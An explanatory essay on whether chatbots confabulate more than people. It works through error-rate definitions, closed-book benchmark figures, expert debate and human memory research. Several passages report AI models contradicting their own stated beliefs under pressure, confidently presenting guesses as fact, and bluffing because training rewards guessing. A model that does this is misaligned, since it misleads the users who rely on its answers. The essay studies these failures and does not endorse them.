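# Do chatbots confabulate more than people, and will they soon match human rates?

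## What counts as confabulation, and how its rate is calculated

Confabulation is filling a gap in memory or knowledge with false statements, presented as true and without intent to deceive. The term comes from the study of brain damage, where it describes patients who sincerely give false accounts in place of lost memories. Psychologists and philosophers later extended it to healthy people, and some AI researchers now apply it to chatbots, although "hallucination" is the more common word for a chatbot's false output. Whether chatbots confabulate more often than people do, and whether their error rates will soon fall to human levels, depend heavily on which errors one counts and what one divides them by.

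### From the clinic to everyday life

Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, gives the example of Henry, who has memory impairments after damage to the frontal part of his brain. Henry correctly says that he is married and has four children. Asked how long he has been married, he says four months, but it has been 30 years. Asked how he can have four children after four months of marriage, he says he adopted them, which is also untrue. Henry is sincere, but he has no reliable memories to draw on, so he gives an answer that is plausible given what he does know. Patients like him typically feel strongly that they are right and resist correction, according to the clinical trial *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*.

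The concept of confabulation goes back to Korsakoff's descriptions of amnesic patients. According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, a systematic review, Bonhoeffer distinguished spontaneous confabulation in 1901 from a "confabulation of embarrassment" that fills a gap in memory. Clinicians now usually speak of spontaneous and provoked confabulation, where "provoked" means that a question prompted it. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, examined 16 patients with severe amnesia and found that either kind can occur without the other. They classed patients as spontaneous confabulators only if they had acted on a false story. One woman, for example, left a test session to watch her children playing on the terrace, although all her children were adults. They measured provoked confabulation by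 the number of false words a patient produced while recalling a list. Two of the six spontaneous confabulators produced a normal number of false words, while several patients who produced a great many never acted on a false belief. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* points out that some confabulations fit neither class. Provoked confabulation is the closer match for chatbots, which mostly produce text in reply to a user.

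Schnider and colleagues also tested the old idea that patients confabulate out of a desire to fill gaps. They wrote a questionnaire in which 15 of the 30 questions concerned things that do not exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?". On average, twelve healthy people answered 0.8 of these fake questions, the spontaneous confabulators 3.2 and the other patients 1.1, and the differences were not statistically significant. Nine patients answered none. This counts against a general urge to fill gaps, although with only five spontaneous confabulators taking the questionnaire, a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The finding also concerns only motive, since a statement can fill a gap whether or not the speaker feels an urge to fill it.

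Healthy people confabulate in a milder sense when they explain their own choices. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, which Bortolotti discusses, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to take the rightmost pair. When asked why, they mentioned qualities such as softness or color, and nobody mentioned position. Bortolotti quotes a definition by Coltheart and Turner that covers both Henry and the shoppers. Under it, a person confabulates when they do not know the answer to a question, or have no access to it, but give one anyway instead of saying "I don't know", with no intention to deceive. This definition applies fairly easily to chatbots because it is based on how a respondent handles a question.

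On that definition, a confabulation need not be false. Someone without access to the evidence may hit on the truth by accident, so Bortolotti prefers to define confabulation by its poor grounds. In *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, Bernecker (2017) goes further and argues that a memory is confabulated when it lacks a proper causal link to the past experience. Both arguments are persuasive as philosophy, but a test can only record whether an answer matches the key. Invented answers that happen to be right therefore count as knowledge, and to that extent error rates understate how often people and chatbots invent answers.

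Lying is not confabulation, because a liar believes that the statement is false. An ordinary mistake is not confabulation either, because it has a basis, though a bad one. For example, a student who repeats a misprinted date from a textbook has remembered it correctly. An honest guess, such as "I'm guessing, but perhaps 1840," also doesn't count, because the speaker has warned the listener.

AI developers measure lying separately from confabulation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its chatbot model Claude Sonnet 5 includes a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated belief when a user or an instruction pushes it to. Sonnet 5 did so on 3.1% of prompts and the more capable Claude Mythos 5 on 8.6%. But Sonnet 5 gave more wrong answers than Mythos 5 on factual questions, so a low lying rate does not show how often a model confabulates. Models also sometimes present guesses as fact.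 When Anthropic tested another model, Claude Opus 5, it found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Ordinary mistakes are the hardest to separate from confabulation. A grader who sees a wrong date usually cannot tell whether the model picked it up from a faulty text or made it up, and most published error rates include both kinds of error.

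### Why a chatbot can answer without knowledge

A language model, the program at the core of a chatbot, writes one word or fragment of a word at a time. Training on a very large body of text adjusts it to assign a probability to each possible next piece, given the text so far. The program picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. This basic procedure doesn't include looking up or checking facts. If the training text gave a famous physicist's birthplace thousands of times, the right town will probably be by far the most likely continuation. If it mentioned a minor provincial architect once or never, some town will still be the most likely continuation of "He was born in", and the model will produce it just as fluently. A model reliably produces "I don't know" only if its training has made that answer likelier than a plausible town.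 Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, traces hallucinations to this prediction of likely words and to gaps and biases in the training text, and adds that the model has neither beliefs nor an intent to deceive.

Shao defines AI hallucinations as outputs that appear plausible but contain fabricated or inaccurate information, a definition that covers more than confabulation. Shao's first example is Google's AI Overview, which writes summaries above search results. In February 2025, it cited an April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers as if it were fact. The system had a source but mistook a joke for a report, which in a person would be called gullibility rather than confabulation.

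### Three outcomes and three error rates

A person or chatbot asked a factual question can give a right answer, give a wrong answer or abstain (decline to answer or say "I don't know"). Let R, W and A be the shares of questions with each outcome, so that they add up to 100%. An error rate can be calculated from these shares in at least three sensible ways, which can give very different results for the same set of answers.

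Anthropic tested Sonnet 5 on AA-Omniscience, a set of closed-book questions on 41 topics, which the model had to answer from memory, without web search or other tools. Sonnet 5 answered 46.9% correctly and 26.5% wrongly, and abstained on the remaining 26.6%. Mythos 5 answered 20.9% wrongly and abstained on 5.7%, which leaves 73.4% correct. Anthropic reports the wrong-answer share for both models, and the other two rates can be calculated from these figures by division.

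| Rate | Calculation | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-answer share | W ÷ (R + W + A) | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Error share among answers given | W ÷ (R + W) | 36.1% | 22.2% |
| Failure-to-abstain share | W ÷ (W + A) | 49.9% | 78.6% |

Sonnet 5's error rate is thus about a quarter, a third or a half, depending on the denominator. The wrong-answer share is the chance that a user who asks one of these questions will receive a false answer. A user who already has an answer can use the error share among answers given to judge how far to trust it. The failure-to-abstain share excludes the questions the model got right and measures how often it answered the rest wrongly instead of admitting ignorance.

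That last rate comes closest to Coltheart and Turner's definition of confabulation, and it reverses the ranking of the two models. Mythos 5 answers correctly far more often, so its users see fewer false answers, but when it doesn't answer correctly, it hardly ever abstains. Some benchmarks call the failure-to-abstain share the "hallucination rate", whereas Anthropic calls the wrong-answer share the most direct measure of factual hallucination. A reader who compares two hallucination rates without checking the denominators may well rank the models in the wrong order.

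None of these rates is safe to use alone. A chatbot that refused every question would be useless, but its wrong-answer share and failure-to-abstain share would both be zero. Anthropic therefore also reports a net score, R minus W, which gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for an abstention. If the probability of being right is p, answering scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so it beats abstaining only when p is above one half. When only right answers count, guessing always beats abstaining. Sonnet 5 had a net score of 0.20 and Mythos 5 had 0.53.

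Abstention can also change from one version of a model to the next. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones, with a slightly lower net score. The change would look like progress or decline depending on whether one counted only the right answers or only the wrong ones.

### Dividing the errors further

All three rates treat wrong answers alike. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose dividing them in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*. They reserve "hallucination" for confident errors, meaning wrong answers given with no expression of doubt, and count expressed uncertainty separately. They then ask the same question again in other words, with other instructions and with different settings for how the model picks its next word, always without adding hints. If any attempt produces the right answer, they call the original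 error a "semantic illusion". If every attempt produces a confident wrong answer, they call it a confabulation. If no attempt produces the right answer but the model expresses doubt at least once, they count the case as expressed uncertainty.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from a well-known trick question. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer two, although they know that it was Noah. The knowledge is there and the wording leads them past it. The practical reason for the split is that the two errors seem to need different remedies: a change of prompt may cure a semantic illusion, while a confabulation probably requires information that the model lacks. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, and the methods did correct semantic illusions far more often than confabulations. (Signals inside the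 model helped more with confabulations than its wording did.)

Kim and colleagues ran these tests on closed-book questions with two small, openly available models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When the instructions only asked for an answer, 36% of the failed questions were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When one added instruction invited the model to say "I don't know," confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. Part of that drop comes from the labeling rule. A single "I don't know" under any of the test conditions moves a question out of the confabulation class, even if the model answered the original question wrongly and without expressing doubt.

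The distinction between confabulations and semantic illusions is also unclear. Gemma answered the typical semantic-illusion question correctly on only 17% of the rewordings, and Llama on 13%. After 30 attempts, some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more rewordings can turn confabulations into semantic illusions but never the reverse, so they treat their confabulation rate as an upper limit on missing knowledge. They found that labels become fairly stable after about ten rewordings. Their definition of confabulation is much narrower than the clinical one, and it would be awkward to apply to people, who would notice the repetition and remember their first answer.

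Kim and colleagues collected 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error, however hesitant, 21% meant output that departs from a supplied document, and 4% meant output that contradicts itself. Only 23% treated hallucination as distinct from uncertainty, and some of those acknowledged the difference without building it into their methods. In a small survey, 23 of the 24 first authors who responded agreed that the two should be kept apart, but only four said that their own work had done so. A "hallucination rate" from this literature may include hedged answers, faulty summaries or both, so one cannot compare it with a human error rate without checking what it counts.

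### What a fair comparison with people needs

A human baseline is the score people get on the same task as the model, under the same rules. The questions have to be the same because the score depends heavily on their difficulty. The score also depends on who takes the test. AA-Omniscience covers 41 topics, more than any one person is likely to master, so one person would fail most of it for lack of knowledge, while a panel with a specialist for each topic might do very well.

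People and chatbots must also be equally free to abstain, and equally rewarded for doing so. People who lose a point for a wrong answer will leave more blanks than people who lose nothing, and a single added sentence had a large effect on the models that Kim and colleagues tested. The questionnaire of Schnider and colleagues is a useful template because it gave patients and healthy people the same real and invented names. A comparable test would give chatbots the same questions and the same instruction to answer as well as they could.

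It is just as important that chatbots and people have the same access to sources, because answering with web search or a library is a different task from answering from memory. The same judge should also mark both sets of answers by the same key, preferably without knowing which came from a machine. Otherwise a half-right date or a misspelled name may be marked correct for one and wrong for the other.

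## The main answers and where they disagree

The best-known public answers rely mostly on examples and arguments about how memory works, not on comparisons of people and chatbots under the same rules. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argues that chatbots make things up much as people do. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, thinks chatbots already do this less often than people, and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, has said they no longer do it. The scientist Gary Marcus argues that chatbots make errors of a different kind. Other writers object to describing the errors in human terms at all. Some of these answers concern how often errors occur and others concern their causes or consequences, so several could be true together.

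### Chatbots confabulate as people do

Hinton, who received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, said on the podcast StarTalk (2026) that "confabulations" is the right word for a language model's inventions and that people confabulate all the time. He argued that an event changes the strengths of the connections between brain cells, and that the brain later uses those connections to construct an account of what happened rather than retrieving a stored file. The account is usually close to the truth for recent events. After several years it is still plausible, but some details are wrong, and the person may be as confident of those as of the correct ones. Hinton's example was John Dean, whose sworn testimony about White House meetings contained sincere errors that tape recordings exposed.

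On Hinton's account, a language model works in a similar way. Training changes the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons, and the model uses those connections to construct an answer. It doesn't store strings of words or particular events. Hinton estimated that a large model has about a trillion connections, roughly 1% as many as a human brain, but gets thousands of times more experience than a person. With so few connections, a model can't keep all of its training text word for word, so it has to reconstruct much of what it produces. Right and wrong details therefore come from the same process, in models as in people. Hinton concluded that "the fact that they confabulate makes them much more like people". He made a similar argument in a lecture at Queen's University, according to the summary in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026).

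Before these talks, the 2023 essay *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate* had already compared large language models (LLMs) with amnesia patients who invent a plausible story about an event instead of admitting that they do not know.

Hinton's comparison plausibly describes how errors arise, but his main human example concerns episodic memory, the memory of events a person has lived through. Factual tests of chatbots cover general knowledge, and chatbots have no personal experiences to misremember. A closer human counterpart would be someone who half remembers a school lesson and supplies a wrong date. Even if people and chatbots make errors through the same process, they need not make them at the same rate. Two witnesses who both reconstruct the past can differ greatly in how much they get wrong and how readily they admit they have forgotten.

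Someone who accepts the likeness could also hold that chatbots currently confabulate more often than people and notice it less, but will eventually reach human rates. Hinton's remarks on StarTalk support only parts of that position. He said that "we've created some artificial overconfidence", which bears on whether chatbots notice their confabulations. He compared current models to "a not very good expert who occasionally tells fibs", but he gave no error rate for models or people, and no date by which models would match human rates. He suspects that AI will eventually become better than people at everything, one area at a time, and he called it an open question whether the gains from larger models and more data are petering out. He also said that people can see a few years ahead but have no idea what will happen in ten.

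Two readers of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, have made the claims about frequency and progress more directly, though from impressions rather than measurements. One wrote that people confabulate too, "Although not quite this much". The other had noticed far fewer hallucinations in GPT-5 than in GPT-4, and far fewer in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5.

Hinton described one way models might make fewer errors. A model could reason from statements it already treats as true and check whether the conclusions contradict other statements it treats as true. A contradiction shows that something is wrong, and the model can learn from it without any new data. Hinton believes that Google's Gemini models are starting to work like this. The method should help most with errors whose consequences contradict other things the model has learned. It would probably help less with a fact such as the birthplace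 of a minor architect, if the training text never mentions it, because a wrong town may be consistent with everything else the model has learned.

A reader of Alexander's blog suggested another explanation for the apparent gap, which is that a model's quick answer is closer to a person's thoughts than to carefully chosen words. People also think of wrong answers, but they often correct them before speaking. If this is right, it would be fairer to compare a chatbot's immediate answers to people's first thoughts, and the answers it gives after reasoning to people's considered answers. Chatbots would then look more human than a comparison with ordinary speech suggests, but this wouldn't help a user who receives the immediate answer.

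### Chatbots already do it less often

TechCrunch reported in May 2025 that Amodei thought AI models probably make things up less often than people do, but "in more surprising ways". The best argument for his view is that models know about so many subjects. Even Hinton, who says models are not quite as good as people at reasoning, thinks they know much more. A person asked about medicine, law, chemistry and medieval history has many more gaps to fill than a chatbot does. People also say many false things in conversation that nobody checks, whereas researchers and users look for chatbots' errors.

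Amodei's claim can be true even if chatbots are much worse than people at admitting ignorance. Suppose a person and a chatbot each face the same 100 questions. The person gets 20 right and 20 wrong, and says "I don't know" to 60. The chatbot gets 75 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 5. (These figures are invented, although the chatbot's are close to those of Claude Mythos 5 on AA-Omniscience.) Both get 20% of the questions wrong. Half of the person's answers are wrong, compared with only about a fifth of the chatbot's. But of the questions they didn't answer correctly, the person gave a false answer to a quarter and the chatbot to four fifths. One observer could fairly conclude that the chatbot is more reliable, and another that it confabulates far more.

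The choice of person matters just as much. A comparison with one average person shows what someone can do alone, but people with medical questions usually ask a doctor, who can refer them to a specialist if the doctor doesn't know the answer. Someone deciding whether to consult a chatbot should therefore compare it with the experts available to them.

Huang went further than Amodei. The Decoder, an AI news site, quotes him as saying that "AI became super useful, no longer hallucinating". It grants that models are improving but calls this claim "Huang's own hallucination". It also points out that his company, Nvidia, profits when people believe in the growth of AI. Amodei has a similar interest because he sells chatbots. Huang had earlier said that a solution was several years away, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'*.

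Taken literally, Huang's claim is false, because Claude Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 gave many wrong answers on AA-Omniscience. A more charitable reading is that chatbots with web search and other tools now make few enough errors in ordinary use to be useful. That could be true even if they do poorly on closed-book questions. But it would not show that chatbots confabulate less than people, since a tool can be useful while making more errors than its user would.

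### The errors differ in kind

Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of neural networks, wrote his best-known reply, *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, after Hinton used him as an example in a talk in Toronto. Hinton said that confabulations are "exactly what people do", and that Marcus was confabulating when he described language models as pasting together text from the web. Marcus replied that ChatGPT had stated, without any evidence, that he owned a pet chicken named Henrietta. He wrote that he had never met a person who made up something so outlandish, except as a joke. "Humans rarely make things up wholesale, LLMs do," he concluded, leaving aside people with disorders such as schizophrenia.

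Marcus suggested that the model may have produced the chicken by combining fragments about him and Gary Oswalt, an illustrator who had worked on a book called *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. He contrasted this with forgetting where he had put his car keys. Drawing on cognitive psychology, he argued that very different mechanisms can produce the same behavior, so people's false statements don't show that they make them for the same reasons as models.

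In *Humans versus Machines*, Marcus argues that people and language models make false statements for different reasons. People lie, misremember, fail to think, take drugs or suffer from mental disorders. A language model has no intentions or emotional states, and it produces all its statements, true or false, by reconstructing likely words. Marcus also argues that models cannot tell truth from falsehood, do not reason reliably and cannot check their own work. He expects some errors even with perfect training data, because the ability that lets models generalize beyond the data also produces false statements.

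Hinton and Marcus both think that a model's true and false statements come from the same process, but they disagree about people. Hinton says that human memory also produces right and wrong details in the same way, sometimes with the same confidence. Marcus lists several separate causes of human error, and Hinton's argument applies to only one of them, misremembering.

The chicken example is a single case, so it can't show how often chatbots or people invent things. People sometimes invent things outright too. Henry, the patient who said that he had adopted his four children, did so with no intention to deceive. But his memory was damaged, and most healthy adults asked about a stranger's pets would presumably say that they didn't know. The example therefore suggests that people are more likely than chatbots to admit when they don't know something, which researchers can measure by asking both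 about details that neither could know.

Marcus also disputes Hinton's claim that models store no text. He cites The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, which includes about a hundred examples of ChatGPT reproducing long passages nearly word for word. These examples show that Hinton's description is too simple, but they don't weaken the comparison between models and people much, because people can also recite a poem by heart and misremember most of what they read last week.

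The claim that models can't check their work is less accurate for current chatbots. It is true of a model's basic procedure, but a chatbot with web search can look up a statement before giving it, and Hinton points out that developers now train models to reason in words before they answer. Neither step guarantees a correct answer, and only measurement can show how much they help.

If Marcus is right about the difference in kind, equal error rates would not mean equal reliability. Suppose two assistants each give 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and the user has time to check 100 from each. The first assistant's errors all fall among 100 answers about obscure matters, which it gives hesitantly, so the user can check those and catch all 50 errors. The second assistant's errors are scattered at random and sound like its other answers, so checking 100 catches about 5 on average and leaves 45.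 The first assistant is therefore far safer to use, though both have an error rate of 5%. The size of an error also matters, since a date that is one year out usually does less damage than an invented court case.

Amodei largely concedes this point with his remark about "more surprising ways". People have a lifetime of practice in judging when other people are unreliable, but little of it helps with an assistant that answers a hard question correctly and then makes something up. Users may get better at this as they learn which topics cause trouble, so the errors could do less harm even if they stay the same.

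Marcus doesn't accept the human rate as a target. He argues that AI research should aim for machines that reason and plan reliably, not machines that reproduce human failings. He expects AI to do better eventually, but probably with a different design in which facts are "first-class citizens" instead of something developers hope will emerge from enough data.

### The human words mislead

Hinton and Marcus disagree about how alike people and chatbots are, but both think the comparison is worth making. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, argue that the usual terms for these mistakes make chatbots harder to understand. A metaphor, they say, should explain an unfamiliar thing through a familiar one, as when people compare the mind to a machine and say they feel rusty. It can fail because the two things are too unlike, because nobody can say which of their features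 correspond, or because the supposedly familiar thing is itself unclear.

They find that "hallucination" fails in all three ways. Researchers disagree about what the word covers. The usual definitions describe a hallucination as a conscious perceptual experience without an outside stimulus, and there is no evidence that chatbots have such experiences. Even if they did, their answers would still be language production, which is more like an action than a perception.

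Pantsar and Fabry think "confabulation" is a somewhat better term but also unsuitable, because researchers use it for too many different things. Restricting it to memory errors would make it clear enough, but those errors concern a person's own past, which a chatbot doesn't have. They also argue that people confabulate partly to make sense of themselves and their experiences, and they see no evidence that chatbots do anything similar.

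Some philosophers prefer a third term, Harry Frankfurt's "bullshit", meaning speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Hicks and colleagues call ChatGPT a "soft bullshitter" because it produces such speech without intending to mislead anyone about its aims. Pantsar and Fabry reply that a computer program has no aims to mislead anyone about, and they recommend plain words such as "inaccurate" and "wrong". They also consider occasional false answers an expected result of a design that gives good answers to most prompts, and not normally a software bug.

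Their case against "hallucination" is strong. Their case against "confabulation" is weaker under Coltheart and Turner's definition, which requires neither a personal past nor a need to make sense of oneself. The shoppers who praised the softness of identical stockings confabulated by that definition, whatever purpose their answers served. Plain words such as "wrong" also don't distinguish an ordinary mistake from an invention.

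The warning still applies to what people infer from the word. Even if "confabulation" fits both people and chatbots, the causes may differ, the same remedies may not work, and chatbots may not improve as people do. Pantsar and Fabry also worry that users who take such words literally will credit chatbots with beliefs and feelings and trust them with emotionally sensitive questions. They suspect that AI companies like the word "hallucination" because it disguises a weakness of the product.

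Alexander also rejects "hallucinations", but he replaces it with another human term, "shameless guesses". *Worth Reading* (2026) summarizes his argument as saying that chatbots guess because their training rewards correct answers and doesn't penalize wrong ones. Exams can create the same incentive. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and a blank earns nothing, guessing raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is greater than k ÷ (1 + k). That threshold is one half under Anthropic's net score, where k is 1, and zero when wrong answers aren't penalized. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten who writes zoology exams deducts 0.3 points for a wrong answer, so students gain from answering only when they are more than about 23% sure.

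Another commenter objected that Alexander's account is too simple. In the first stage of training, a model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The lower the probability it gave to the actual piece, the larger its penalty, so confident errors are penalized heavily. Alexander's account fits later training better, when developers grade complete answers and can decide how heavily to penalize wrong ones. The commenter thought the major companies were probably already penalizing guesses to some extent.

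Quick improvement is easier to imagine on Alexander's account than on Hinton's. If chatbots invent answers mainly because they are rewarded for guessing, developers could make them do it less by changing the rewards, without teaching them any new facts. The chatbots would then refuse to answer more often, and *Worth Reading* suggests that a chatbot that often admits ignorance is bad for business. People who always bluff face a penalty too, because, as one of Alexander's readers remarked, "you quickly learn not to ask them".

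The word "guess" is harder to justify than "confabulation" because people who guess usually know they are guessing, though a shameless guesser doesn't admit it. A patient like Henry believes what he says. Which term suits a chatbot therefore depends on whether anything inside it distinguishes a guess from a memory, and on whether it can report the difference. One reader of the blog pointed out that an internal difference doesn't guarantee the ability to report it, since human brain activity can differ between true and false memories even when people endorse both equally. A commenter who appears to be Alexander says that an earlier draft also compared chatbots with patients who have Wernicke's, a brain disorder linked to confabulation. He now calls that comparison "a red herring" and keeps the one with exams.

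### What would decide between them

Five questions separate these positions, and each can be answered at least in part with evidence.

1. How often do people confabulate? Hinton says that they do it all the time, and Marcus says that they rarely invent things wholesale. Both would be right if small distortions were common and complete inventions rare, so the two need separate counts.

2. How often do chatbots confabulate? Huang's claim requires a rate close to zero. No single figure will do, however. A New York Times article by Metz, which Pantsar and Fabry quote, argued in 2023 that nobody can definitively determine the rate, because chatbots can respond to almost any request in countless ways. Rates for particular tasks are still possible, and a chatbot may do well on short factual questions and badly on citations.

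3. What happens when people and chatbots do the same task? This is the most direct test of Amodei's claim.

4. Who knows when they are inventing? If a model registers that an answer is a guess but states it as fact, Alexander's term fits better than Hinton's. The answer also matters for Marcus's argument about reliability, since an error that comes with a warning is much easier to catch.

5. Will the decline in errors continue? Alexander's account suggests that better incentives could bring large gains, while Marcus expects errors to persist until the design changes. A falling error rate on benchmarks would not settle this by itself, because models could achieve it by learning more facts while still bluffing whenever they reach the limits of their knowledge.

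## How often people confabulate

How often people confabulate depends on what they don't know or have forgotten, so the evidence gives some support to both Hinton and Marcus. In one small test, healthy adults answered only about 5% of questions about people and things that do not exist. But when people forget a detail of how they heard important news, they give a different one more than half the time, usually with confidence. Most other measurements fall between these, and many come from tasks that psychologists designed to cause errors.

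### Memory for events

John Dean's testimony, which Hinton uses as his example, is unusually well documented. In June 1973 Dean, President Nixon's former counsel, described dozens of meetings to the Senate committee investigating the Watergate burglary and its cover-up. He had no notes or diary, so he used newspaper clippings to remind himself what he had been doing at each point. The committee learned only later that Nixon had secretly recorded the conversations in his office. Neisser (1981), in *John Dean's Memory*, compared the testimony with the transcripts of two meetings.

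The first meeting took place on September 15, 1972. Dean testified that Nixon asked him to sit down, said that his chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, had kept him informed, praised Dean's work and was pleased that the case had stopped with a minor figure, Gordon Liddy. Dean also recalled warning Nixon that the matter might start to unravel. In the transcript, Nixon says none of these things at the start of the meeting, though he praises Dean later. Dean gives no warning and instead predicts that "nothing is going to come crashing down". Neisser concluded that Dean's account of the opening was wrong in its gist as well as its wording.

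Dean's cross-examination shows how persistent questioning can lead someone to invent quotations. Senator Baker asked whether Nixon had actually said that nobody in the White House had been indicted. Dean answered vaguely, then admitted that he couldn't recall. Baker kept pressing for Nixon's exact language, and Dean eventually offered a remark about how difficult his job had been, which he said was close to Nixon's own words. He later insisted that he had told Nixon the matter was "contained", a word that appears nowhere in the transcript.

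Dean did much better on the meeting of March 21, 1973, where he gave Nixon a report he had prepared in advance. He remembered the gist of the first hour correctly but almost nothing of the roughly 45 minutes after Haldeman joined them. He also remembered Nixon saying that a million dollars could be found to meet the burglars' demands for money. Nixon said this several times on March 21, but Dean placed it in a meeting eight days earlier. Neisser suggested that many vivid memories of a single occasion really combine several similar occasions, and called such memories "repisodic".

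Neisser didn't think Dean was lying, because the real conversation of September 15 was just as damaging to Nixon as the one Dean described. Dean was also right about the most important facts, that there was a cover-up and that Nixon knew about it. One could therefore score his account of that meeting as almost entirely false or as essentially true. Two meetings are also too few to establish a rate, and Neisser guessed that Dean's ambition made him reconstruct more than most people would.

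Neisser and Nicole Harsch later studied ordinary witnesses. On the morning after the space shuttle Challenger exploded in January 1986, 106 students at Emory University wrote down how they had heard the news, according to library.tis.today's *Neisser & Harsch (1992)*. Two and a half years later, 44 of them answered the same questions again. According to *Flashbulb Memories as Narrative Tales* (Harsch, 2010), the researchers then compared the two accounts. Students could earn two points each for where they were, who or what told them, and what they were doing, with one point for a partly correct answer. Lesser details, such as the time of day, could earn one more point.

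The average score was 2.95 out of 7. Three students had a perfect score, and 15 scored 0 or 1. The share of students with a false memory is therefore 93% if any score below 7 counts as one, and 34% if only a score of 0 or 1 does. Only 11 students remembered filling in the first questionnaire.

*Phantom flashbulbs* (1992) describes one student, "RT", who wrote on the day after the explosion that people had walked into her religion class and started talking about it. In 1988, she said she had been watching television with her roommate when a news flash came on, and she gave every part of this account the highest confidence rating. She probably didn't invent the television, because her first account mentions that she went to her room after class and watched the coverage there. She seems to have remembered watching that coverage and mistaken it for the moment she first heard the news.

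Neisser and Harsch proposed this explanation for many of the errors. The day after the explosion, 21% of the students said they had learned of it from television, but two and a half years later 45% gave accounts centered on television. Such errors are milder than inventing an event, but the person still fills a gap with a false statement and believes it.

The researchers interviewed 40 of the students about three years after the explosion and tried to recover the original memories with hints. They then showed the students their original handwritten accounts. Many were surprised, and none of those who had misremembered said the original memory had come back. Most whose stories had changed seemed to prefer the new version. One suggested he must have filled in the first questionnaire in a hurry. Patients who confabulate typically resist correction, and these healthy students showed a mild form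 of that resistance.

In a larger study, *A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory for the Attack*, Hirst, Phelps and colleagues (2015) report on 202 people who completed a survey within a week of the attacks of September 11, 2001, and again in 2002, 2004 and 2011. Six questions were about how they had heard the news, including where they were, what they were doing and how they felt. After 11 months, 63% of the answers matched the first survey, and after ten years about 60% did, so most of the forgetting happened in the first year. Average confidence stayed above 4 on a 5-point scale, and in the last survey confidence had no detectable relation to consistency.

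These figures measure consistency, which isn't quite the same as accuracy. Nobody recorded how each person really heard the news, and even a report from the first week can be wrong.

The participants also very rarely left a question blank. In 2011, 99.5% answered at least five of the six questions. If 60% of the details were consistent, the average person had 2.4 details that did not match their first report. On average, at most about one of those can have been a blank, so at least 1.4, or 58%, were different answers. This is roughly comparable to the failure-to-abstain share, which was 50% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 79% for Claude Mythos 5 on AA-Omniscience. The tasks are too different to rank people against chatbots, and asking people where they were on September 11 more or less assumes that they remember. But the results do show that healthy people often fail to abstain when they don't remember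 something about their own past.

Hirst and colleagues argue that such people believe they are remembering, because they would be less confident if they were simply filling gaps with guesses. That still fits Coltheart and Turner's definition of confabulation.

The participants tended to correct their mistakes about the attacks, with help from outside information. More of them knew where President Bush had been that morning after Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11* showed him receiving the news, and the improvement was greater among those who had seen the film. They had no similar source for where they themselves had been, and by 2011 they were repeating more than 60% of the inconsistencies that had first appeared in 2002, according to Pacific Standard's *We Don’t Always Remember Public Tragedy Very Accurately*.

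Even for this one kind of memory, rates vary widely between events. Hirst and colleagues found that 30% of their participants were consistent on at least five of six details after 11 months. In a study by Conway and colleagues of memories of Margaret Thatcher's resignation, 85.6% of British participants remembered at least four of five details exactly. Hirst and colleagues suggest that the scoring, the questions or something exceptional about the resignation may explain the difference.

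### Memory for words

Researchers who study memories of public events have to check them against early reports, but in a laboratory they can control exactly what people see or hear. The Deese-Roediger-McDermott task uses word lists such as "thread, pin, eye, sewing, sharp, point, pricked, thimble, haystack, pain, hurt, injection." These words all bring "needle" to mind, but "needle" isn't on the list. Many people later recall it anyway, even when the experimenter urges them not to guess. Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) call this perhaps the most impressive laboratory demonstration of false recall.

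In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, published in 1995, 36 students heard six such lists. After each one, they wrote down the words they remembered, with instructions to include only those they were reasonably confident about. They recalled 65% of the words they had heard. They also wrote down the missing word after 40% of the lists, about as often as they recalled words from the middle of a list.

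The students then took a recognition test, rating how sure they were that each word had been on a list. They accepted 84% of the missing words, compared with 86% of the words they had heard and 2% of unrelated new words. They were certain that 58% of the missing words had been on a list. Recalling the lists first may have made these errors more likely.

The same experiment also gives an error rate much lower than 40%, which is the chance of falling for a trap. Each list had 12 words, so a student who recalled 65% of them wrote down 7.8 correct words on average. The missing word added 0.4 wrong words per list. Other wrong words appeared on 14% of the lists, which adds another 0.14 if we assume one on each of those lists. Wrong words therefore made up only about 6% of what the students wrote, which is closer than the 40% to the error share among answers given.

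Most of the six lists also came from those that had caused the most errors in Deese's 1959 experiment. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, later tested 36 lists and found large differences between them. On the strongest lists, 60% or more of people recalled the missing word. Experimenters can therefore raise or lower the error rate by choosing different lists.

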